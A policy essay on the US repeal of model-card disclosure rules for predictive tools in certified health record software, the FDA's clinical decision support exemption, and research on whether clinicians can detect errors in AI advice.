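Epic kept the information sheet on its first sepsis model confidential, and no federal rule at the time specified what such a sheet had to contain. Since January 2025, the United States has required developers of certified health record software to give users a standard set of facts about the predictive tools they supply. People in the industry call this set of facts a model card or "nutrition label". The government finalised a repeal in October 2026, and the requirement ends on 28 December.

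Officials concluded that clinicians rarely opened the model cards. Opponents of the repeal answered that the cards' main readers were the committees that choose and monitor a hospital's software. Neither side had much evidence about who had read the cards.

### The 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for health record software. Developers join voluntarily, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some programmes of Medicare, the public insurer for older people, and nearly all of them use it. In January 2024 ONC published a rule called HTI-1. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the repeal, explains that certified software offering a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had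 to make 31 "source attributes" describing the tool available to users. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that these descriptions had to be in plain language and accessible from the software, directly or through a link.

The table groups the attributes and shows what a card might contain for an invented tool that predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days.

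| Group | What the developer describes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and funding | Who built the tool and who paid for it | The record software company, with its own money |
| Purpose and population | The output, its intended use and the intended patients | A score from 0 to 100 for adults about to go home |
| Limits | Uses to avoid, known risks | Not for patients leaving after childbirth |
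| Training data | Where the data came from, and whether the tool uses facts such as race, age or social circumstances | 200,000 stays at four city hospitals; uses age and postcode |
| Validation | How and where somebody tested the tool | One further city hospital |
| Performance | How well it did | AUC of 0.74 |
| Maintenance | How the developer monitors and updates it | Yearly check, updates as needed |

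A hospital in a farming area could learn from this card that the developer trained and tested the tool only in cities, where patients live closer to a clinic. The hospital would then have good reason to try the tool on its own records first. The card also shows that the tool uses postcodes, which may stand in for income or race.

Developers also had to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied in their products. This made the cards more informative, because a developer that had never looked for risks could truthfully write that it knew of none. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach*, developers had to submit a summary of their risk management to a public ONC website. Many commenters on the draft of HTI-1 feared that the rule would expose trade secrets, but ONC saw no new risk to proprietary information.

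HTI-1 required disclosure but set no minimum accuracy. The developer of a poor tool could comply by describing it properly, and hospitals had to judge whether it was good enough to use.

### How the cards were supposed to improve care

AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* explains that the attributes were meant to help organisations judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. ONC expected hospitals with this information to select and use more accurate tools. It estimated the benefits for two examples. For sepsis, it forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from wider use of more sensitive models.

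Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with sepsis a year and replaces an alert that catches 50% of them with one that catches 65%. Staff then get a warning for 150 more patients, and some of those warnings will come early enough to help. To choose between the alerts, the hospital needs to know the sensitivity of each.

It also needs comparable figures, which are harder to get. The Mass General Brigham results showed that two cards could report AUCs of 0.85 and 0.94 for the same tool. A careful reader could find the difference by comparing how the developers had validated their models, but anyone in a hurry would buy the tool with the higher AUC.

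### From proposal to repeal

When ONC issued HTI-1, it cited two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity and one on safe AI. President Trump revoked both on 20 January 2025, a few weeks after the first software with the new cards reached hospitals. Three days later he ordered agencies to review what they had done under the AI order. In April the EHR Association, which represents developers of electronic health records, sent ONC a list of rules it wanted removed or changed and criticised the model card requirements.

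ONC released its proposal, HTI-5, on 22 December 2025 and published it formally a week later. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven others, including the one that contained the model cards. ONC accepted comments until 27 February 2026. TechTarget reports that the American Hospital Association opposed removing the model cards entirely. The LTPAC HIT Collaborative (2026), which speaks for long-term care, asked ONC to ensure that the cards remained available for governing algorithms and keeping them safe. California's attorney general objected on the last day for comments. Nonalgorithmic writes that a large majority of comments opposed the removal.

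The final rule came out on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC had scaled back its plans significantly, removing 14 criteria instead of 34 and keeping basic privacy and security requirements it had wanted to drop. But it removed both the model cards and the risk-management duty. The EHR Association (2026) was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but didn't mention the cards in its statement. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the federal audit office GAO, gives 28 October as the publication date and 28 December as the date most of the rule takes effect.

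### What the repeal saves

The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule and all future years. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, breaks it down as $108.1 million a year, continuing indefinitely from 2027, with a discount rate of 7%. Discounting makes later savings count for less, so the whole series is worth about $108.1 million ÷ 0.07, or $1.544 billion, today.

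Dividing the total savings by the number of changes would not give the model cards' share either. The proposal would have removed more than twice as many criteria as the final rule, yet its projected savings were slightly lower, at $1.53 billion (Healthcare Innovation, *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program*, 2025). ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) estimated that all the proposed certification changes together would save developers more than 1.4 million hours in the first year, or about 4,000 hours per developer.

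Some of the burden linked to predictive tools had little to do with the model cards. HTI-1 required certified software to support predictive tools that used any item from a standard list of patient data. The list included items few tools would ever need, such as the type of a patient's phone number. Developers told ONC that this requirement was expensive and of doubtful value. ONC proposed a shorter list in HTI-5, which would have addressed that complaint even if the cards had stayed.

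Writing a model card should cost fairly little for a developer that already has the facts. A developer that has never tested its tool outside the hospitals that supplied the training data would pay much more if it chose to do so, but that testing is more likely to help patients than writing the card.

### What the government knew about readers

ONC (2025) justified its proposal to remove the cards by citing developers' reports that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them. It also said it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one source attribute, or that the requirement had led a hospital to remove a bad algorithm or test one on local data. ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would be valuable to hospitals and clinicians, and that the benefits it had forecast in HTI-1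 were not appearing.

The report about clinicians came from the EHR Association's letter of 16 April 2025, when the requirement had been in force for less than four months. Developers are well placed to know what users do with their software, but they also had to pay for the cards.

ONC did not cite any counts of how often people opened the model cards. In the same proposal, it had much better evidence about a function that helps clinicians combine lists of a patient's medicines from different sources. It cited developers' own test reports, which showed, for example, that Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications. ONC could have asked the developers how many people had opened the model cards, broken down by job title.

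The lack of published research is also weak evidence about whether the cards worked, because less than a year passed between the first cards and the proposal to repeal the requirement. By comparison, the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model appeared 20 months after the last hospital stay it covered. A study of the cards' effect would need to follow hospitals as they chose tools and then measure how those tools performed.

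ONC could reasonably reply that a costly rule should have to be justified by evidence of its benefits, and that opponents of the repeal had more than a year to find a hospital that had used a card to reject a tool. Even a few such examples would make the case for the cards much stronger. But ONC also dropped its own forecast of savings without measuring what hospitals had done.

Still, few clinicians plausibly opened the cards. A nurse with six patients has no time to read about training data every time an alert appears. If her hospital relies on her to learn from a card that the readmission tool isn't meant for patients leaving after childbirth, she will probably miss it. The hospital should turn the alert off for those patients.

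That is a job for a committee, so a model card can have a large effect even if few people read it. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 clinicians and a separate ten-person committee that approves software. All ten members read the readmission tool's card once and decide to turn the tool off on the maternity ward. Only 0.5% of the 2,010 people have read the card, but the decision affects every patient on that ward.

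### The reply that hospitals' committees were the readers

The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that the model card requirement was meant mainly for procurement officers, compliance staff and quality committees, rather than individual clinicians. These groups needed a common minimum of disclosure to compare vendors and audit the tools they had bought. Some of the public comments made the same point, according to Nonalgorithmic.

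This reply fits the way hospitals are supposed to work. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a governance guide for academic medical centres, lists the source attributes among the documents a hospital must collect before it accepts a clinical AI tool. According to the guide, HTI-1 also led several major centres to adopt model cards as a standard format. Even if this is true, a checklist can't show whether anyone read the documents carefully or refused a tool because of them.

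California had better evidence that hospitals needed information. In August 2022 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an inquiry into how health care organisations dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. The California Department of Justice (2026) reports in its comment on HTI-5 that many hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors built their models, and said that vendors often treated important information as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this affected bias.

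The inquiry began more than two years before the cards became mandatory, so it is mainly evidence of the problem HTI-1 was meant to solve. The department says providers have affirmed that clear information from vendors is important, but in its letter it names no hospital that changed a decision after reading a card.

The department also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. This is unsurprising, because they had joined an organisation devoted to responsible AI and calling transparency important in a survey takes little effort. The coalition's introduction of its own model card in 36 health systems is stronger evidence that health systems value transparency, because using a card takes staff time. But those systems volunteered, and they may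 have little in common with a small hospital that has no AI specialist.

One of the department's examples shows what an expert could find in a model card. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that a widely used algorithm was much less likely to recommend Black patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future costs and treated them as a measure of medical need. Black patients had less access to care and therefore cost less, so the algorithm made them look healthier than they were. If a card had described the output honestly as "predicted cost", a committee member who knew about unequal access could have raised the problem before the hospital bought the tool. A busy doctor who saw only a risk score would have had little chance of noticing it. But Obermeyer's team found the bias by analysing data, and a committee might not have spotted it from the card alone.

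The department argues that if some hospitals found the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them. It is particularly worried about inadequate or misleading cards, and mentions a Texas settlement with a health AI company accused of making false claims to hospitals. ONC could also have kept the documents for committees and dropped only the requirement to make them available inside the record software. That would have addressed the point about busy clinicians without removing the information that buyers use.

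### Leaving it to other regulators

According to Nonalgorithmic's account of the final rule, ONC also said that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Many predictive tools inside health record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the discrimination rule to cover them.

That rule, made under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires health care organisations to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use factors such as race, sex, age or disability. A hospital that bought its tool rather than building it has to ask the vendor. From 28 December the certification programme will no longer require vendors to answer, so hospitals will still have the legal duty but not the standard document that would have helped them comply. California therefore argued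 that the repeal moves part of the burden from developers to hospitals.

The discrimination rule also leaves out much of what the model cards covered. For example, a sepsis alert that misses two-thirds of cases in every patient group may treat all groups equally but still work poorly.

The developers had a stronger argument about unequal treatment. HTI-1 applied to companies with certified software, so a company that sold a similar tool without certification could ignore it. ONC admitted that its legal powers did not reach all of these competitors. This put certified developers at a disadvantage, because they had to pay for disclosure and might lose sales by revealing a weakness. California replied that almost all hospitals use certified products, so even an incomplete rule covered much of the market. It also warned against setting standards by the "lowest common denominator".

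ONC's remaining justification was that the requirements held back innovation and conflicted with the president's AI policy. California pointed out that an executive order does not exempt an agency from justifying a rule. ONC based its claim about innovation on what developers had told it. Disclosure could also help a small company with a good product, since test results on a model card might persuade a hospital that had never heard of the company. Neither ONC nor California offered a measurement of which effect is larger.

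### What hospitals can still get by contract

Hospitals can still ask developers for the same information under HTI-5. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and requesting them again with every model update. Developers have already produced cards for their existing tools, so an initial request should take them little work. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* notes more generally that contracts and market demand may keep functions in use after ONC stops certifying them.

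A contract can also do more than HTI-1, which gave hospitals information but no guarantee of performance. The hospital could insist on a three-month trial in which the software calculates scores but hides them from staff. It could also require the readmission tool to flag at least 60% of the patients who return within 30 days, and reserve the right to cancel if it doesn't.

Small hospitals have less power to bargain with vendors for test results. A group with 50 hospitals can refuse to buy a tool without them, but a 25-bed hospital that keeps all its records in the vendor's software can't easily threaten to leave, because moving the records would be expensive and disruptive. The small hospital is also less likely to have a statistician who can test the tool independently, so it has more need of the vendor's information. HTI-1 entitled it to the same model card as the large group.

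Private requests may be less efficient too. If 300 hospitals each send a vendor their own questions, the vendor has to answer 300 questionnaires, and some of the paperwork that ONC wanted to remove will come back. A voluntary standard such as the coalition's card could prevent that if enough buyers accept it. But contracts often contain confidentiality clauses that stop one hospital from warning another about a weakness it found in the vendor's documents. Vendors will also no longer have to publish summaries of their risk management.

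Hospitals can also keep their own records, which may be more informative than a model card. Nonalgorithmic describes records from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 58% of them, which raised the total to 84%. The 58% isn't an error rate, because some of those requests may have been difficult cases that the AI was right to pass on. But it shows how much depended on human review, which a description of the AI's training data could not have shown. The public learned these figures only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

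A hospital's equivalent would be a log of every score, what staff did about it and what happened to the patient. The log would show when a tool gets worse but not why. After 28 December, certified developers will no longer have to keep their model cards up to date, so a hospital could receive a retrained readmission model in 2027 while the card on file still describes the version it bought in 2026.

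## Whether clinicians can check an AI's reasoning

When ONC repealed the model card requirement, it left the safety of algorithms partly to the FDA. But the FDA has no authority over some of this software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, a tool that meets certain other conditions doesn't count as a medical device if its developer shows clinicians the basis for its recommendations so that they can check the advice themselves. Clinicians then have to oversee the tool without a regulator having reviewed it first.

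There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A program that matches a patient's record to a published guideline, and displays the guideline, is much like a textbook, and textbooks don't need FDA approval. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), a law article, adds that the FDA arguably never had the power to regulate some of the software Congress exempted, partly because the First Amendment limits the regulation of software. But the exemption depends on the assumption that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong, and experiments testing that assumption have mostly had discouraging results.

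### The four conditions

The agency explains how it reads the law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not binding. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or streams of readings such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, a single blood test result or a clinical guideline.
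3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient, and leaves the decision to her.
4. The developer intends her to be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The wrist X-ray tool does not qualify for the exemption because it analyses images, however well its provider explains it. A program that works from the radiologist's written report could qualify. One glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but readings every 30 minutes from a glucose monitor count as a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. The government can end a tool's exemption if it finds that the tool would be reasonably likely to cause serious harm, but it must first give notice and invite comments.

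### What counts as independent review

The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition on independent review by stating the tool's purpose, users and patients, and listing the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how it works, what data they relied on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out anything missing. Much of this also appeared on ONC's model cards, but developers said most clinicians lacked the time or background to use them.

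The FDA doesn't think clinicians can check an AI's reasoning when a decision is urgent, because they are unlikely to have time. It therefore regards a sepsis alert as a medical device, no matter how well the developer documents it.

Two examples from the guidance show how much can depend on the documents alone:

| | Cancer drug list | Depression treatment list |
|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient | Ranks authorised depression treatments for a patient |
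| Where the ranking comes from | Outcomes in a database of clinical studies | Outcomes in a database of clinical studies |
| Is the decision urgent? | No | No |
| Full reports of the studies | Provided | Not provided |
| Studies that best match the patient | Identified | Not identified |
| Warnings from the product labels | Provided | Not provided |
| FDA's conclusion | Not a device | A device |

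The developer of the depression list could apparently take it out of the FDA's jurisdiction by adding the missing information, without changing how it ranks treatments. That gives developers a good reason to disclose, and the information is useful to a careful doctor. But suppose a ranking is based on eight trials and a doctor needs ten minutes to skim each report. Skimming them all would take 80 minutes, much longer than an appointment. A family doctor who treats depression along with everything else probably doesn't know the trials already, though a cancer specialist might know the ones in their field.

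In another example, the FDA would treat software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram as a device, even though its developer reports training it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. That disclosure isn't enough because the doctor still can't see exactly which information the software uses, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which facts most influenced the advice.

Independent review is most realistic when software applies a rule that a person could apply. The guidance describes a program that lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a practice guideline. A doctor can compare the details with the criteria and spot an outdated test result. If the software is a neural network, the developer can tell her about its training data and how it performed in testing, but she still can't follow how it weighed a patient's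 age against their blood pressure. She can review only the evidence that the tool usually works, and a hospital committee with a statistician could do that better.

The FDA nevertheless allows such tools to qualify. In a webinar, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), an official said that even deep neural networks could meet the conditions. In a March 2026 town hall, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), another official said the same of large language models. He added that the agency had no specific recommendations for usability testing to show that clinicians can independently review a tool's advice, though it might ask a developer for such tests if it had doubts. A developer can therefore claim the exemption without first testing whether clinicians can find the tool's mistakes.

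### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA was stricter in its 2022 guidance. It held that software giving one specific answer was a device, because clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer than to choose carefully from a list. For example, its definition of a device covered software that used a patient's diagnosis and biopsy result to pick a specific chemotherapy drug.

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The agency now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It also added an example very similar to the chemotherapy tool, in which software shows a doctor that a patient belongs to the group for whom a certain drug is approved. That software is no longer a device if the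 doctor can review the basis for its advice. More therefore depends on the independent review condition than before. The developer will also usually be the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports critics' argument that the 2022 version held back useful software by imposing conditions Congress never wrote. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), a senator asked the agency what evidence on automation bias it had reviewed and whether it knew of any harm to patients. The 2026 guidance still bases its account of automation bias on one source, a paper from a 2004 aerospace conference, although researchers have since run many experiments with doctors.

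Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the FDA's revisions incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the agency didn't ask for public comment first. They quote FDA commissioner Marty Makary as saying that the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". One revision does take account of how people read, by advising developers to put the information that matters most for the decision first and to avoid overloading clinicians.

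### A biased model that 457 clinicians could inspect

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians would notice a faulty model when its explanations revealed the fault. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

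The clinicians saw two cases without AI, as a baseline, and then six with it. A reasonably accurate model gave the advice in three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased gave it in the other three. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see explanations too. These were heatmaps, which coloured the areas of the X-ray that most influenced the model's answer. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant areas outside the lungs, such as bones whose low density is a sign of old age.

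Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much each kind of advice changed their accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians gave about one extra wrong answer in every nine. Explanations reduced this loss of accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have offset less than two-thirds of the loss.

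Jabbour told the magazine The Hospitalist that the team had meant the flaws to be obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model. Accuracy fell mainly because clinicians diagnosed diseases patients did not have.

This was an online survey, and clinicians might be more careful with a real patient. Radiologists might also have made better use of the heatmaps. The models couldn't have qualified for the Cures Act exemption either, because they analysed images. A heatmap is a different kind of evidence from a guideline or a trial report, and a doctor may be better at noticing that a guideline is for children than that a heatmap highlights a collarbone. The experiment shows that clinicians can miss a plainly visible fault, which is a problem for the exemption's central assumption, but it didn't test the kind of review that the FDA describes.

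Clinicians may struggle to check an AI's reasoning partly because of where they look. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes an experiment in which intensive-care doctors treated simulated sepsis patients, then saw safe or unsafe advice from an AI along with explanations. The doctors looked longer at unsafe advice than at safe advice, but they did not spend noticeably more time on the explanations when the advice was unsafe. They seem to have recognised that something was wrong by comparing the advice with their own plan for the patient.

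### When a visible model makes mistakes harder to notice

Heatmaps give only a rough idea of how a model reached its answer, so better explanations might help more. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed people the entire model. In four experiments, they asked 3,800 members of the public to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help.

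The model was a formula that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. All participants saw the same facts about the same apartments, and the same predictions for nearly all of them, so any difference in judgement had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

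People who saw the two-feature formula understood the model better, in the sense that they were better at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw no formula, even though relying on them more would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers then tested whether people would catch a serious mistake. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not include the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't, even though the figure that caused the mistake was on their screen. A second experiment using typical US prices had the same result.

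The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the last experiment, they showed some participants a note saying the apartment had an unusual layout. With the note, the difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't almost disappeared. In another experiment, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than in the earlier experiments.

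The participants were members of the public paid a few dollars, and a doctor knows far more about sepsis than most people know about New York property. But a doctor's attention is also limited, and a long explanation could distract her from noticing that her patient is unusual, which may be the best clue that the tool is wrong.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice, the arrangement that most rules on human oversight are designed for.

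People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained its answers or showed how confident it was made no significant difference.

What mattered more was whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The researchers illustrate this with one team's experiments on three tasks, two of which gave these results:

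| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were good at recognising birds apparently also knew when to ignore the AI, while those who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had no good basis for overruling it, and their corrections made the results worse. If this explanation is right, human oversight of individual decisions is least reliable where the AI is better than the overseer, which is also where companies have the most reason to use AI.

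The overseer may still be useful there. The researchers measured average performance, and a person who slightly lowers average accuracy could be worth having if she prevents a few disasters. For example, a doctor who wrongly overrules ten good suggestions about vitamin doses but stops one fatal overdose saves a life, even though she makes the decisions less accurate overall.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the searching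 and data extraction, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage.

This time, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. This is the best recent evidence in favour of explanations, but it comes from an exploratory analysis, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from those without in other ways.

Higher accuracy also doesn't show that people caught more mistakes. An explanation can raise accuracy by persuading people to follow an AI that is usually right. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor working alone is right in 75. If explanations led her to accept everything, she would be right in 90 cases but would no longer catch any of the AI's ten mistakes. To find out whether explanations help with oversight, researchers have to count the cases in which the AI is wrong separately, as Jabbour's team did.

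### What has helped

Changes to how people work with the AI have a better record than explanations, although the evidence is limited. The note about unusual apartments worked because it told people which cases needed a second look. A hospital's software could similarly warn a doctor that her patient is younger than anyone in the training data. Developers can add this warning only if they have recorded who was in that data, so documentation could help even clinicians who are too busy to read it.

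Another approach is to divide the cases between doctors and the AI. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compares ways for them to share the reading of chest X-rays for a severe lung condition. The AI was more accurate on the easier images and doctors on the difficult ones. The AI's estimates of its own uncertainty were also generally better than the doctors' estimates of theirs. When the AI read every X-ray first and doctors read the ones it was uncertain about, the results were better than when either worked alone. *AutoAnalysis* also links dividing the work to better results.

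But this gain comes from having people check fewer cases. If the AI is confident and wrong, no doctor sees the image. A biased model like Jabbour's, which has learned to treat old age as a sign of pneumonia, may make such errors with high confidence. A hospital that divides cases this way would therefore need doctors to read a random sample of the confident cases as well.

Evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In another, 118 people compared three kinds of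 explanation. They understood and trusted the AI more when it showed how an image would have to differ for its answer to change. But they were not medical experts, and greater trust helps only when the AI is right.

Training may not be enough, although legislators tend to prefer it as a remedy and the EU AI Act expects overseers of high-risk systems to be aware of automation bias. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. Those who received correct advice scored about 85%, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases scored about 73%. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm, but it didn't prevent it.

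Developers could test their AI's explanations before relying on them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one method. The researchers showed clinicians an AI's suggested insulin doses with its reasons. In ten cases, without telling the clinicians, they scrambled the reasons so that a fact about the patient appeared beside an influence that belonged to a different fact. If clinicians accept a dose as readily with scrambled reasons as with real ones, the explanation isn't helping them check the dose. The FDA could ask for a test like this before it accepts that a tool's users can review its advice independently.

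### London's case for tools nobody can explain

If explanations do so little for clinicians, perhaps medicine shouldn't insist on them, as Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report*. He pointed out that doctors already rely on treatments nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it works. This is justified because careful testing has shown that the drugs help.

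London also thought that people overrate explanations, because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. In the 1980s, for instance, many doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. The reasoning was easy to follow, since such heartbeats can be a sign of danger. Then a large trial found that patients on some of these drugs were more likely to die. A hospital that demands an explainable tool may end up with a less accurate one and miss more diagnoses. London proposed validating each system for a specific use and discouraging other uses.

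One reply is that validation can miss a fault that is obvious on looking inside the model. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model consisted of readable rules, and one was that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data, because hospitals had treated those patients as emergencies and often put them in intensive care. Sending them home would have been dangerous. The researchers decided against using the most accurate model, a neural network, because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that they couldn't see.

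London could answer that the researchers had validated the model for the wrong use. It predicted who would die under normal care, but the hospital wanted to know who could safely go without that care. A trial of that use would have exposed the mistake, but possibly only after asthma patients had died at home. Reading the model's rules cost less than a trial would have and harmed nobody. This is a good argument for models that people can read, but the readers here were researchers with time to study the model. A doctor in a busy emergency department might never have noticed the asthma rule.

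Another reply is that software is less stable than a drug. An aspirin tablet is the same at every hospital and from year to year, whereas the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model varied between hospitals, and Epic later rebuilt it. Each hospital would have to run the validation London relies on and repeat it after updates, and many don't have the staff. That weakens his position in practice, but explanations of single scores wouldn't substitute for that validation, since they don't reveal error rates.

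Patients may also want reasons, for example to challenge a decision or choose between treatments. London's argument is much less convincing for these purposes, because a tool's average accuracy doesn't show whether it was right about a particular patient. This is a reason to give patients explanations, whether or not explanations help doctors catch mistakes.

### Green's case against relying on the overseer

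In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, because the policies assume they can, governments feel safe adopting faulty or controversial algorithms that they might otherwise have rejected. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility for the harm.

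Suppose a vendor sells a tool that is often wrong about older patients and states that a clinician must review every recommendation. A hospital finds that statement reassuring and buys the tool. When a doctor accepts a bad recommendation, the vendor can point out that reviewing it was her job, and the hospital can say that it followed the instructions. Without the promise of human review, someone might have asked whether the tool was good enough to use at all.

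Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one for that decision, and show evidence that any human oversight it plans, such as having people check individual decisions, will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the review ended in approval.

This would be slow. Clinicians in Jabbour's experiment did better with the accurate model than without AI, so a rule that kept such a model out of hospitals for two years would lead to some wrong diagnoses. Institutions can also fail, as when JPMorgan's reviewers approved a bad risk model that they had the expertise to reject. Green wrote about government agencies, which answer to voters in a way that private hospitals don't, so a private hospital would need a substitute for the public review, such as a committee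 that includes patients.

His demand for evidence is the part hospitals and regulators could adopt most easily. Before relying on clinicians to catch a tool's mistakes, a hospital could give 50 of them a set of cases with known errors in the tool's advice and count how many of the errors they find. If they caught 90% of the errors, the hospital would have good grounds for relying on them, but if they caught 30%, it should improve the tool, restrict it or refuse to buy it.

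The Cures Act exempts some clinical software from FDA review because individual clinicians are supposed to be able to check its reasoning themselves, but neither Congress nor the FDA requires evidence that they can. This is probably acceptable for tools that apply a published guideline. It is hard to justify for tools based on complex machine learning, because explanations of single outputs have not reliably helped people notice when such tools are wrong.

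Green's alternative would still depend on documentation, because an institution can't judge a tool without knowing how the developer built and tested it. None of these experiments tested whether documentation can be used this way. The participants saw a formula, a heatmap or a short explanation and had to decide about individual cases, without a technical file, the power to demand more data or several weeks to check the developer's claims.

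## Welfare algorithms in the Netherlands and Australia

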